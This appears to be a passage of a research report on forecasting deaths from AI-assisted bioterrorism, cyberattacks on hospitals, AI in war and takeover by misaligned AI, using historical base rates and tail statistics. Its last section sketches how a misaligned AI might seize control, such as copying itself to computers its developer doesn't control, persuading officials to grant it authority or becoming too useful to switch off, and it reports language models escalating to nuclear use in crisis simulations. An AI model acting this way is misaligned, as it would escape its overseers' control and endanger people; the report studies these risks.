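E and D also have to use the same threshold. Because E is the chance of reaching 10,000 deaths, D has to be the average death toll of epidemics that killed at least 10,000 people. Including smaller outbreaks in that average would make the forecast too low, because E already accounts for attacks that fall short of the threshold.

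Whether natural epidemics are the right reference class depends on what the attacker releases. A copy of a known virus would spread from person to person and face immunity, vaccines and quarantine, as in a natural epidemic. The death toll could still differ from those in the record. Righetti notes that an attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make, which need not be deadly. But an attacker also wants to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so using the natural distribution unchanged is a reasonable starting point.

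Righetti's second scenario involves a newly designed pathogen. AI or another technology also helps to identify a virus that experts expect to be comparable to COVID-19, so he raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million, with a range from 100,000 to 100 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 (4,000–985,000). Nearly all of that increase comes from the higher D, which is Righetti's judgement, since no past epidemic shows how much deadlier a designed virus would be. The six experts' median estimate for this scenario was higher, at 68,000 deaths a year.

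In the survey that Righetti used to check his figures, respondents, especially the experts, thought a human-caused epidemic was much less likely to kill more than 100 million people than the historical data imply. Righetti suggests that designing such a virus may be very hard, and one of his reviewers argued that vaccine developers could work faster if they knew the genetic sequence from the start. Even so, a pathogen might get past the defences that limited earlier epidemics, and the historical distribution could then greatly understate the chance of extreme death tolls. A forecaster who uses that distribution should report separately how many of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, because the record supports that part of the estimate least.

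## Cyberattacks, where the record counts money more than deaths

Cyberattacks are frequent and researchers have counted some kinds well, but hardly any has a recorded death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death came in June 2025. Forecasters can therefore use past records to estimate how often attacks happen, but they have almost no data for estimating how many people an attack might kill. For biological attacks, they have almost no past attacks to count, but they can use death tolls from natural epidemics.

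### Counting the attacks

Ransomware attacks on American health care providers are among the better-counted cyberattacks. Researchers found 374 from 2016 to 2021, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, and the yearly number rose from 43 to 91. Of these attacks, 166 (44%) disrupted patients' care.

For their working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay combined a security company's data with the breach reports that US law requires from health care providers, then searched the news for signs of disruption. Of the 374 attacks they listed, 74 hit hospitals. Some struck several at once, so they affected 163 hospitals, or about 4% of those in the country. This gives a base rate of roughly 0.7% of hospitals a year, with a known exposure.

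Like records of terrorism, the list leaves out attempts that failed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A rise in the total therefore wouldn't show whether AI had increased the number of attempts or their chance of success.

### Estimating deaths from hospital statistics

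Ransomware attacks on hospitals might not kill patients. McGlave and colleagues note that American hospitals often give treatment that doesn't help patients, so a week with less treatment might do little harm. To find out, they matched their list of attacks to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

They compared patients who were in a hospital when an attack began with patients who had left the same hospital in the previous five weeks. This comparison alone would mislead, because patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. They therefore made the same comparison, for the same dates, at hospitals elsewhere in the state that were not attacked. The difference between the two results is their estimate of the attack's effect.

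The final version of *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimates that attacks on hospitals raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, an increase of about a third compared with the average rate of 3.74%. The standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. The estimate is 1.40 points when the comparison group is hospitals attacked later.

The average attacked hospital admitted about 3,300 Medicare patients a year, according to Neprash and colleagues' appendix. Assuming each stayed five days, about 46 of them would be in the hospital when the attack began, and 1.27% of 46 is 0.6 deaths. Across 163 hospitals, that makes about 95 deaths in six years, with a range of 30 to 160. ThreatDown's *ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, a security company's blog post, quotes a lower estimate of 42 to 67 Medicare deaths over the same period.

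No hospital would notice an average of 0.6 extra deaths among a few dozen patients, some of whom would have died anyway. Researchers can detect these deaths only by pooling data from many attacks. A forecaster can get an average from the pooled data, but can't tell whether most attacks killed about one patient or a few killed ten and the rest killed nobody, and so can't estimate a tail exponent or an exceedance rate.

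Even the average is uncertain. In the working paper, the main estimate was only 0.77 points, and chance alone would produce an effect that large about 7% of the time. McGlave and colleagues also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Perhaps some of the patients would have died within weeks anyway, or the data were too noisy to show a lasting effect. But the effect was larger (1.28 to 1.87 points) in the 31 attacks that led hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay scheduled care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

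Mortality did not clearly increase among patients at neighbouring hospitals. But the 95% range for the nearest hospital is about −0.9 to +0.9 points, so the data don't rule out a sizeable effect there.

### Deaths that investigators attributed one at a time

The death that officials confirmed in 2025 followed a June 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. The patient, who was at King's College Hospital, died unexpectedly during the disruption. A patient safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, according to a hospital trust statement carried by Manx Radio. The investigation did not conclude that the patient would have lived if the result had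 come on time.

The evidence in other cases is weaker. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mentions a woman in Germany who died after an attack delayed her emergency care, and a lawsuit over the death of an American infant. German prosecutors later decided they couldn't blame the attack for the woman's death. The parties settled the lawsuit, and a settlement doesn't establish the cause of death.

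Straw and colleagues also collected 316 examples of harm to patients, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The examples range from deaths to faulty door locks, so the total is not a count of casualties. The researchers did not calculate an overall effect because the studies measured different things. The collection is more useful for learning how an attack can hurt people, such as by disabling radiotherapy machines.

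A death enters the record only if somebody investigates it and publishes the result. The American data imply about 95 deaths from 2016 to 2021, but no health official anywhere is known to have confirmed one in that period. A forecaster who used only confirmed deaths would greatly underestimate the risk.

### What WannaCry did to English hospitals

WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread around the world in May 2017, infected 34 hospital trusts in England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that the infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients than usual during the week of the attack. Deaths in their emergency departments did not differ from those at other trusts.

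This finding does not rule out extra deaths. The 95% range was −0.1 to +0.1 deaths per trust per day, which allows for as many as 24 extra deaths over 34 trusts and seven days. The study also left out deaths on the wards, where the American researchers found their effect.

A later study of English hospitals, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, reports the opposite. Hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about seven points higher on a mortality index in 2017. Such indexes usually set the average at 100. If this one does, and the score covers the whole year, the attack could explain the gap only if deaths that week were nearly five times the normal number. It seems more likely that hospitals with neglected computers also had other problems that raised their scores.

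### Why losses in money don't convert into deaths

Financial losses from cyberattacks appear to have a heavy tail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* attributes much of the expected damage to rare, catastrophic attacks. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, is probably the most expensive cyberattack so far. US officials put the damage at about $10 billion.

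Data on stolen medical records also suggest a heavy tail. MSUToday (2025) reports a study which found that ransomware accounted for 11% of American health care breaches in 2024 but 69% of the patient records exposed. The largest 11% of breaches must therefore have exposed at least 69% of the records. In a power law with tail exponent a, the largest share p of events accounts for p^(1 − 1/a) of the total, so

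0.11^(1 − 1/a) ≥ 0.69, which gives a ≤ 1.2

This figure is rough because it relies on a single year, and one enormous breach could account for it. It also counts breached records, which are a poor guide to financial losses and an even poorer guide to deaths.

Even for one attack, the estimated loss depends on what people count. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that infected trusts failed to provide £5.9 million worth of treatment during the week of the WannaCry attack. The British health department estimated the loss at about £92 million, mostly for restoring data and systems afterwards. Neither estimate measures how many patients were harmed.

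Financial losses from cyberattacks don't convert reliably into deaths. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an average hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue during an attack. With 0.6 deaths per hospital, that is one death for every $2.5 million lost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At $300 billion, the same ratio would give an absurd 120,000 deaths a year. Most of that money is lost to fraud, theft and interrupted business, where no patient is waiting for treatment. Thieves took 78 million records from the American insurer Anthem in 2015 without having to stop anyone's medical care. An attack that disables a laboratory may cost far less and still delay an urgent transfusion.

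### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk, published a method for estimating how much AI adds to such losses in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
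3. Estimate those factors without AI, from past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

For cyberattacks there are four factors:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

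SaferAI applied the method to nine types of attack. It rated attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states) and compared the risk without AI to the risk if attackers had full use of the best AI available in October 2025.

| Level of attacker | Type of attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | Higher |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Theft and sale of passwords | Higher |
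| 3 | Overloading of websites | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase. The largest of the four factors varied across the nine models, but it was never attempts per attacker. It was also unclear from the models whether AI helps skilled or unskilled attackers more. Forecasters therefore can't treat AI as only increasing the number of attacks, because damage per attack changes too.

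Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

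For the other eight models, a language model simulated five experts. When SaferAI compared the two methods on the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower. Its estimate of the total increase in risk was also far smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten. If its estimates were similarly low for the other eight models, those models show less risk than human experts would have expected, and the two decreases might disappear.

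SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. For simplicity, the models measure all harm in dollars, even in the two sabotage scenarios where people could die. Someone forecasting deaths could keep the first three factors but would have to replace the fourth with deaths per successful attack.

This gives a rough but usable estimate for ordinary attacks on hospitals. At the 2021 rate of 91 attacks a year on health care providers, about 40 hospitals would be hit each year, which implies 23 extra deaths a year among Medicare patients, with a statistical range of 7 to 39. If AI raised the number of successful attacks by a fifth and changed nothing else, it would add about five deaths a year.

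### Whether AI has already changed the numbers

AI systems have become much better at hacking tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in late 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases its estimates on a 32-step simulated attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The simulation is closer to a real intrusion than Cybench is, but like other tests of skill, it doesn't measure how many real attacks succeed.

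Evidence that AI has affected real victims has to come from counts of attacks and losses, where its effect is hard to isolate. Attacks on American health care providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, growing about 16% a year before criminals had access to modern chatbots. If AI had raised the number of attacks by a fifth, the increase would look like 15 months of growth at that rate.

Losses are even noisier, since ransom payments and recovery costs can change greatly from year to year. Insurers' claims would have the same problem, and their totals also depend on how many companies buy cover. A very large effect would be easier to see. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If recorded losses barely changed, the modellers would know that something was wrong.

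To measure a smaller effect, investigators would again have to record which attacks AI helped with, and separate crimes from intrusions by AI agents acting without instruction.

### Failures on a scale that nobody has recorded

The average of 0.6 deaths comes from attacks in which other hospitals could help. McGlave and colleagues found that an attacked hospital treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week, while the number of emergency visits in the surrounding area hardly changed, because nearby hospitals took almost all the displaced patients. In England in 2017, other hospitals also took patients when five infected trusts had to divert ambulances, and a researcher stopped WannaCry's spread on the day it struck. Ghafur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened in a larger attack.

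The effects of small attacks are little help in predicting those of large ones. In an invented example, ten hospitals of equal size each run at 85% of capacity, and an attack forces a hospital to send away a quarter of its patients. If criminals attack one hospital, the other nine can easily take the displaced patients. The remaining hospitals can still cope when four are down. With five down, the displaced patients would need the capacity of about 1.06 hospitals, but the other five have only 0.75 of a hospital's capacity free. Deaths could then rise steeply, and the record of the first four attacks would not have shown that risk.

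Forecasters also can't calculate the chance of such a failure by treating attacks as independent, because hospitals share owners, suppliers and software. At 0.7% a year per hospital, the chance that separate, independent attacks would hit five particular hospitals in the same week is practically zero. But one attack in the American data hit 22 hospitals, and the attack on Synnovis affected several at once by disabling a laboratory they all used.

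The record is thinner for attacks on power and water. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours. No cyberattack has left a large region without power for weeks. Such a blackout could stop water pumps and leave hospitals without generator fuel at the same time, so shorter outages are a poor basis for estimating how many people it would kill.

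A forecaster would have to model these events from their parts:

- how many power plants, waterworks or hospitals depend on the same software or supplier
- the chance that an attacker can disable them together
- how long repairs would take, and how long backups would last
- how many people depend on each service, and how fast their risk of death rises without it

For a given failure, the expected deaths are then

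D = n₁h₁(t) + n₂h₂(t) + …

where each n is the number of people who depend on one service and h(t) is the extra chance that one of them dies if the failure lasts t days. The services aren't independent, so h for hospital patients has to be higher if the water is off too.

The number of deaths depends heavily on how long the failure lasts. If generators last three days and harm begins only when they stop, a four-day blackout causes one day of harm and an eight-day blackout causes five. AI that helped attackers double the length of a blackout could therefore far more than double the deaths. AI could also prevent nearly all of these deaths by helping engineers restore power within three days.

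Some of the numbers for forecasting deaths from cyberattacks can come from disasters that didn't involve computers. McGlave and colleagues found that ransomware raised hospital deaths about as much as nursing strikes did in earlier research, which suggests that the loss of care matters more than its cause. Storms and equipment failures have caused long blackouts, and researchers can count the deaths that followed. Repair times from these blackouts are harder to apply to cyberattacks because an attacker, unlike a passing storm, may strike the same system again.

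## Wars in which AI is used

Historians have estimated death tolls for hundreds of wars over 2,000 years, so forecasters have far more data on deaths from war than on deaths from cyberattacks. But the distribution of war deaths has a much heavier tail than that of terrorism deaths, and researchers disagree about how far it can be extrapolated to wars deadlier than the Second World War. AI could also affect wars in several ways, some of which would change the shape of the distribution.

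### Two datasets of past wars

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) analyses wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), summarises the results. The data contain 95 wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and a new one began every 1.91 years on average. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. A power law with a density exponent of 1.53 fits the 51 wars that caused at least 7,061 battle deaths.

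Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a broader list of 565 conflicts since the year 1. The list includes civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. It counts civilians as well as soldiers, so its death toll for the Second World War is 73 million. Cirillo and Taleb report the shape parameter ξ, which is one divided by the tail exponent.

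They fitted their curve to the recorded death tolls, then to the same tolls rescaled to the 2015 world population. Six papers and a book on battle deaths, which Clare and Martin review in *How Bad Could a War Get?*, give a similar range of exponents.

| Data | Published number | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset, interstate wars | Density exponent 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, deaths as recorded | Shape 1.50 | 0.67 |
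| Cirillo and Taleb, rescaled | Shape 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Works reviewed by Clare and Martin | Density exponents 1.35–1.74 | 0.35–0.74 |

All these tail exponents are below 1. With an exponent of 0.63, wars ten times as large are only about four times as rare, whereas terrorist attacks ten times as large are 25 times as rare.

The old death tolls are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. To test how much this matters, Cirillo and Taleb drew tolls at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and the tail exponent hardly changed. When they resampled the conflicts at random, the exponent reached 1 in fewer than 0.5% of the samples. These tests deal with random errors but help less with a bias that affects a whole period, such as historians' habit of grouping many separate campaigns under one name, like the Mongol invasions.

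Rescaling death tolls to the 2015 population matters more for the largest wars. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period may have killed 38 million people, about 19% of the world's population at the time. The same share of the 2015 population would be more than 1.3 billion people. Rescaling therefore raises the largest death toll in the data from 73 million to more than 1.3 billion. It also shortens the average time between conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, from 93 years to 35.

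Clauset argues against dividing war deaths by world population. Doing so assumes, for example, that doubling Canada's population would add to the violence of a war in Yemen, and there is little evidence that deaths in war grow in proportion to population. Dividing by population also makes almost any steady series look like a decline, because the world's population has grown so much.

### Correcting for a finite population

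To avoid the infinite mean that an exponent below 1 implies, Cirillo and Taleb transform each death toll Y before they fit the curve:

Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]

L is the smallest toll they include and H is the world population, 7.2 billion. The transformation barely changes the tolls of ordinary wars but greatly increases those near H. A toll of 73 million stays about the same, 1 billion becomes 1.08 billion, and 7 billion becomes nearly 26 billion. The transformed toll, Z, has no upper limit, so they can fit a standard heavy-tailed curve to it and then convert the results back into deaths.

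The fitted curve gives a finite average of 36.9 million rescaled deaths among conflicts with at least 145,000, compared with 17.7 million in the data. The curve's average is higher because it accounts for possible wars larger than any that have happened.

The correction lowers the estimated rate of enormous wars only modestly. With a tail exponent of 0.63, the rate falls by about 5% for wars with at least a billion deaths and by about 30% for those with at least 5 billion. The correction also assumes that the number of people alive is the only limit on a war's deaths. If some practical limit capped deaths at 2 billion, the implied average would be about 40% lower.

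### Whether large wars have become rarer

The world has had relatively few large wars since 1945. Clauset defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset kept the years in which wars began and repeatedly drew their sizes at random from the whole record. In 62% of these simulated histories, some period of 64 years had five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a 27-year period as violent as 1914 to 1939. Neither pattern shows that the underlying risk changed. Clauset estimated in 2018 that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

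The 62% counts a quiet period anywhere in the record, but someone who expected nuclear weapons to prevent large wars would look only at the years after 1945. At the average rate for the whole record, the chance of five or fewer large wars in those 64 years is about 15%. That is still weak evidence of a change, but stronger than a 62% chance would be.

Clauset also finds that wars begin at a roughly constant rate. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds instead that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, which would mean more clusters of conflicts and more long quiet spells. If that is right, a few decades of peace or of frequent war are even weaker evidence that the risk has changed.

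If the risk is constant, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A rough calculation by hand comes close. The 51 wars in the tail amount to 0.28 a year, and the share of them that reach 16.6 million deaths is

(16,634,907 / 7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.016

The product is 0.0046 a year, or a 37% chance per century. The published figure of 43% is probably higher because it averages over many fitted curves, and the curves with heavier tails raise the average more than those with lighter tails lower it. If the risk has halved since 1945, the published figure should fall to about 24%.

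### Wars much larger than the Second World War

Clare and Martin cite the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose book *Only the Dead* fits a power law to battle deaths. Under his curve, each war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion battle deaths, roughly everyone alive. If a new war starts every two years, the chance by 2100 is 18% for a war at least twice as deadly as the Second World War and 1.2% for an extinction-level war. Clare had earlier used these figures to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%.

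Arden Koehler, of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people had died. Clare and Martin accept that some scepticism is justified. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, whom they cite, argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts, because public pressure for peace grows as more people are drawn in and because such wars become too complicated to manage. Clare and Martin don't find either explanation fully convincing. Given nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and military AI, they see no strong technological reason why war deaths would stop short of extinction. But the fact that weapons could kill everyone doesn't show that a war would go on until they did, let alone that the chance of this follows a curve fitted to smaller wars.

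Analysts can get a risk estimate a billion times lower from almost the same data by changing what they measure and which curve they fit.

Braumoeller and Clauset count deaths per war. The alternative is to measure the share of humanity that war kills each year. This has an advantage for forecasting extinction, because a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without ending humanity if enough children were born in the meantime. The world's population grew even during the Second World War. But the years of a long war aren't independent, since a very deadly year often follows another, and most curve-fitting methods assume independence. A power law fitted to either measure gives an extinction risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, so the choice of measure matters little by itself.

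Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose that the rate of wars with at least x battle deaths follows Clauset's power law multiplied by e^(−x/c), where c is 200 million. This cut-off is invented, but it could represent governments becoming less willing or able to keep fighting as deaths mount.

| Battle deaths, at least | Power law, wars per century | With the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
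| 1 million | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 8 billion | 0.02 | less than 10^(−19) |

One war in the 181 years of data had at least 10 million battle deaths. The power law implies 1.09 such wars over that period, and the other curve implies 1.04. No test could distinguish the curves on that evidence, yet their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of more than 10^17. Clare and Martin found that only two of the works they reviewed had tried other curves, and that alternatives fitted well in both.

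A forecaster with several plausible curves has to combine them. Suppose five curves fit equally well and give yearly extinction risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, 1 in 100 million, 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 trillion. The median is 1 in 100 million, and the mean is about 1 in 50,000. If each curve has the same chance of being right, the mean is the correct probability. Some people prefer the median because they worry that one extreme curve will decide the result. If that curve is less believable than the others, they should explicitly give it less weight. If the highest-risk curve gets a weight of 1% and the other four share the rest equally, the combined risk is about 1 in 800,000, which is more than 100 times the median.

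An astronomically small estimate requires near-certainty that the heavy-tailed curves are wrong, and 95 wars are too few to provide it. Estimates near 1% a century assume that the power law holds for wars hundreds of times larger than any in Clauset's data. Clare and Martin acknowledge that such extrapolations are very sensitive to the data and the choice of curve, and this caveat also applies to tiny estimates from the same data.

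### How AI could change the numbers

AI could make wars more frequent, because leaders might trust a faulty warning system or expect AI to give them a quick victory. It could also prevent wars, for example by giving both sides a more accurate picture of who would win. If AI caused a fifth more wars with the same distribution of sizes, Clauset's 43% chance per century would rise to 49%.

Faster escalation would change the shape of the tail. The planning model of terrorism, in which the tail exponent is d/g, gives a rough estimate of the effect if g is the rate at which deaths in a war grow and d is the rate at which leaders end wars. If AI raises g by 10% but leaves d unchanged, an exponent of 0.63 falls to 0.57. If the tail starts at 10,000 deaths, wars with at least 10 million deaths would then become about 1.5 times as frequent, and those with at least a billion nearly twice as frequent.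 If AI also raised d by 10%, the exponent wouldn't change and wars would be shorter.

Doubling the deaths per engagement might not double the deaths per war, since an army that loses soldiers twice as fast may surrender sooner. If deaths in every war did double, the rate of wars above any given size would rise by a factor of only 2^0.63, or about 1.55, where 0.63 is the exponent of the distribution's tail. The tail is so heavy that for every 100 wars above a given size, only about 55 are between half that size and that size, and these are the wars that doubling would move above it.

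Deadlier engagements might also change the tail of the distribution of deaths per event within a war. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* fitted power laws to the deaths in individual events and found density exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 (tail exponents of 1.5 to 2.5). The exponent fell temporarily when events were deadlier. In the study's model, this is consistent with a bigger role for larger or more robust fighting groups. AI that coordinated large groups of drones could plausibly lower the exponent too. The study covers only two wars, and its statistical support is weak. Its exponents describe single events, so they can't replace the much lower exponents for whole wars.

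AI could put fewer soldiers in danger by replacing pilots and infantry with machines. Halving the deaths in every war would cut the rate of wars above a given death toll by about 35%. But governments might be more willing to fight if fewer of their own soldiers would die, and a 55% increase in the number of wars would cancel that reduction.

| Effect of AI | What it changes | Rate of wars with at least 10 million deaths |
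|---|---|---|
| A fifth more wars start | Frequency | × 1.2 |
| Deaths grow 10% faster, peacemaking does not speed up | Shape of the tail | × 1.5 |
| Deaths in every war double | Deaths per war | × 1.55 |
| Deaths in every war halve | Deaths per war | × 0.65 |
| Deaths halve, but 55% more wars start | Both | × 1 |

These effect sizes are invented, except where they follow from the exponent. They show that a small change in escalation can matter about as much as doubling the number of deaths.

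Replacing soldiers with machines also affects which wars the datasets count. Clauset's data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A war fought mostly by machines could fall below that threshold while killing many civilians, and the number of recorded wars would then fall even if wars were no less frequent. Battle deaths were a poor guide to total deaths even in past wars. The Second World War killed more than four times as many people as died in battle.

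Researchers would need a very long time to detect most of these changes from yearly counts. If the historical rate is one new interstate war every 1.91 years, they would need about eight years for an even chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 190 years for a 20% increase. Detecting the fall in the exponent from 0.63 to 0.57 would take roughly 480 wars, or nearly five centuries at the rate of about one conflict a year since 1500 in Cirillo and Taleb's list.

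### AI in current wars and simulated crises

Armed forces already use AI. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software to help select targets for bombing. Neither war started because of AI, and these examples don't show how many more or fewer people died because of it.

Comparing the death tolls of wars in which AI is used with those of earlier wars wouldn't show how AI affects the number of deaths. The largest war in Clauset's data caused more than 16,000 times as many battle deaths as the smallest, so a few wars with AI could easily be unusually large or small for other reasons. Armies that use AI also tend to be richer and to have more of every other weapon. Better evidence would come from comparing similar units or strikes within one war, for example whether a drone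 with automatic steering hits its target more often than one without it. Even that would measure only part of AI's effect on deaths, because if attacks become more accurate, commanders might need fewer of them or might attack many targets they would previously have left alone.

Evidence on how AI might affect leaders' decisions comes mainly from simulations in which language models play rival governments in an invented crisis. At each turn, a model picks an action, from opening talks to launching a nuclear strike, and researchers record how far the crisis escalates. Models have escalated in these games, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to be careful about letting them advise on real crises.

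The share of games that end in nuclear use is not a base rate, however, because the researchers start every game with a crisis and choose the available actions and how much pressure the players are under. A hundred games with the same model and scenario are closer to one leader replaying one crisis than to 100 separate crises, so running more games gives a more precise result for that model but doesn't broaden the sample of crises. In most governments, people would also still have to accept the model's advice and carry it out.

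A forecaster could use the result as one factor in a longer calculation:

extra wars per year = crises per year × chance that leaders consult a model × change in the chance that it recommends attack × chance that leaders follow the advice

The change in the third factor is measured against the advice leaders would otherwise get. Suppose there are two serious crises a year, leaders consult a model in 5% of them, the model recommends attack 30 percentage points more often than human advisers would, and leaders follow the advice one time in ten. That makes 0.003 extra wars a year, or about one every 330 years. If leaders consulted a model in every crisis, there would be about one extra war every 17 years. As with tests of skills, the forecast depends mostly on factors that the simulation doesn't measure.

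Simulations are more useful for comparisons. If researchers give the same crisis to two groups of human players, one with advice from a model and one without, the difference between the groups is an estimate of the model's uplift for that step. Officials in a real crisis might not behave like the players, but both groups of players would have the same invented starting point.

### The range of war sizes that the record supports

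For wars between states with conventional weapons, a forecaster can use the frequency of wars and the distribution of deaths up to about the size of the Second World War, which had 17 million battle deaths and some 70 million deaths in total. Forecasts of smaller wars have much better support. Clauset's curve implies only about four wars with at least a million battle deaths in the whole 181-year record, so the estimated rate of the very largest wars depends on the curve and a few cases. Forecasts should also allow for the possibility that large wars have become rarer since 1945.

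The historical record still gives a rough estimate of the rate of wars with up to about 100 million battle deaths, but only as a range across several curves. At 100 million deaths, the rates from the power law and the curve with a cut-off at 200 million differ by less than a factor of two. A cut-off at 50 million would also be hard to rule out, and it would reduce the rate of wars of that size by 86%.

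The estimated probability of a war that kills a billion people or more depends almost entirely on which curve is fitted to the casualty records, and no longer on the past wars themselves. Past wars also can't be used to estimate the probability of smaller wars fought with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, because these weapons caused almost none of the recorded deaths. As with terrorism, forecasters who disagree about the curve can still agree on the percentage by which AI increases the probability, as long as AI changes only how often wars start.

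## Takeover by misaligned AI, for which no casualty record exists

The datasets contain no smaller versions of a takeover by misaligned AI, so forecasters who want a numerical estimate for it have to count other kinds of event or reason about causes. A war that killed a billion people would be far larger than any on record, but smaller wars would still help forecasters understand how it might start.

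### The four questions applied to takeover

An AI system would itself decide whether to attempt a takeover. The number of attempts would depend on how often training produces a system with unintended aims, and on whether that system concludes that control would serve them. Nobody has measured either for a system capable of takeover.

The attempts might also not be independent. Militant groups mostly make their own decisions, but copies of one AI model have the same training and may all act the same way. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 0.1% chance of trying to seize control. The chance of at least one attempt is 63% if the systems act independently, but only 0.1% if they all act the same way.

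Nobody has observed the steps by which a misaligned AI would take over and harm people. It might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, persuade officials to give it more authority, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. Researchers can test some of these steps separately, but they have no record that covers the whole sequence from decision to deaths, as records of bombings do.

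Some human takeovers have ended because armies ran out of soldiers, conspirators betrayed each other, or dictators died. Software doesn't age, however, and a copy can keep running after an operator deletes the original. AI would still need electricity, chips and, for now, people to maintain both. These needs might limit a takeover early on, but there is no past case to judge from.

Casualty records count deaths, which may be neither the aim of a takeover nor a good measure of its harm. No one would survive to record a takeover that killed everyone. Forecasters therefore cannot use these records to estimate how often takeovers happen or how many people one would kill.

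### Why "it has never happened" is weak evidence

No AI system has ever taken over, but how much that tells us about the risk depends on exposure, meaning the time during which some system could have succeeded. Consider two invented hypotheses in which the chance of a takeover, once capable systems exist, is 20% a year or 0.1% a year.

| Years with capable systems | Chance of no takeover at 20% a year | Chance of no takeover at 0.1% a year | How strongly a clean record favours the lower rate |
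|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Not at all |
| 1 | 80% | 99.9% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 33% | 99.5% | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 11% | 99% | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 1% | 98% | 85 to 1 |

Before capable systems exist, both hypotheses predict the same thing, so a century without a takeover can't favour either. After ten years with capable systems and no takeover, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should give the higher rate only about a 10% chance.

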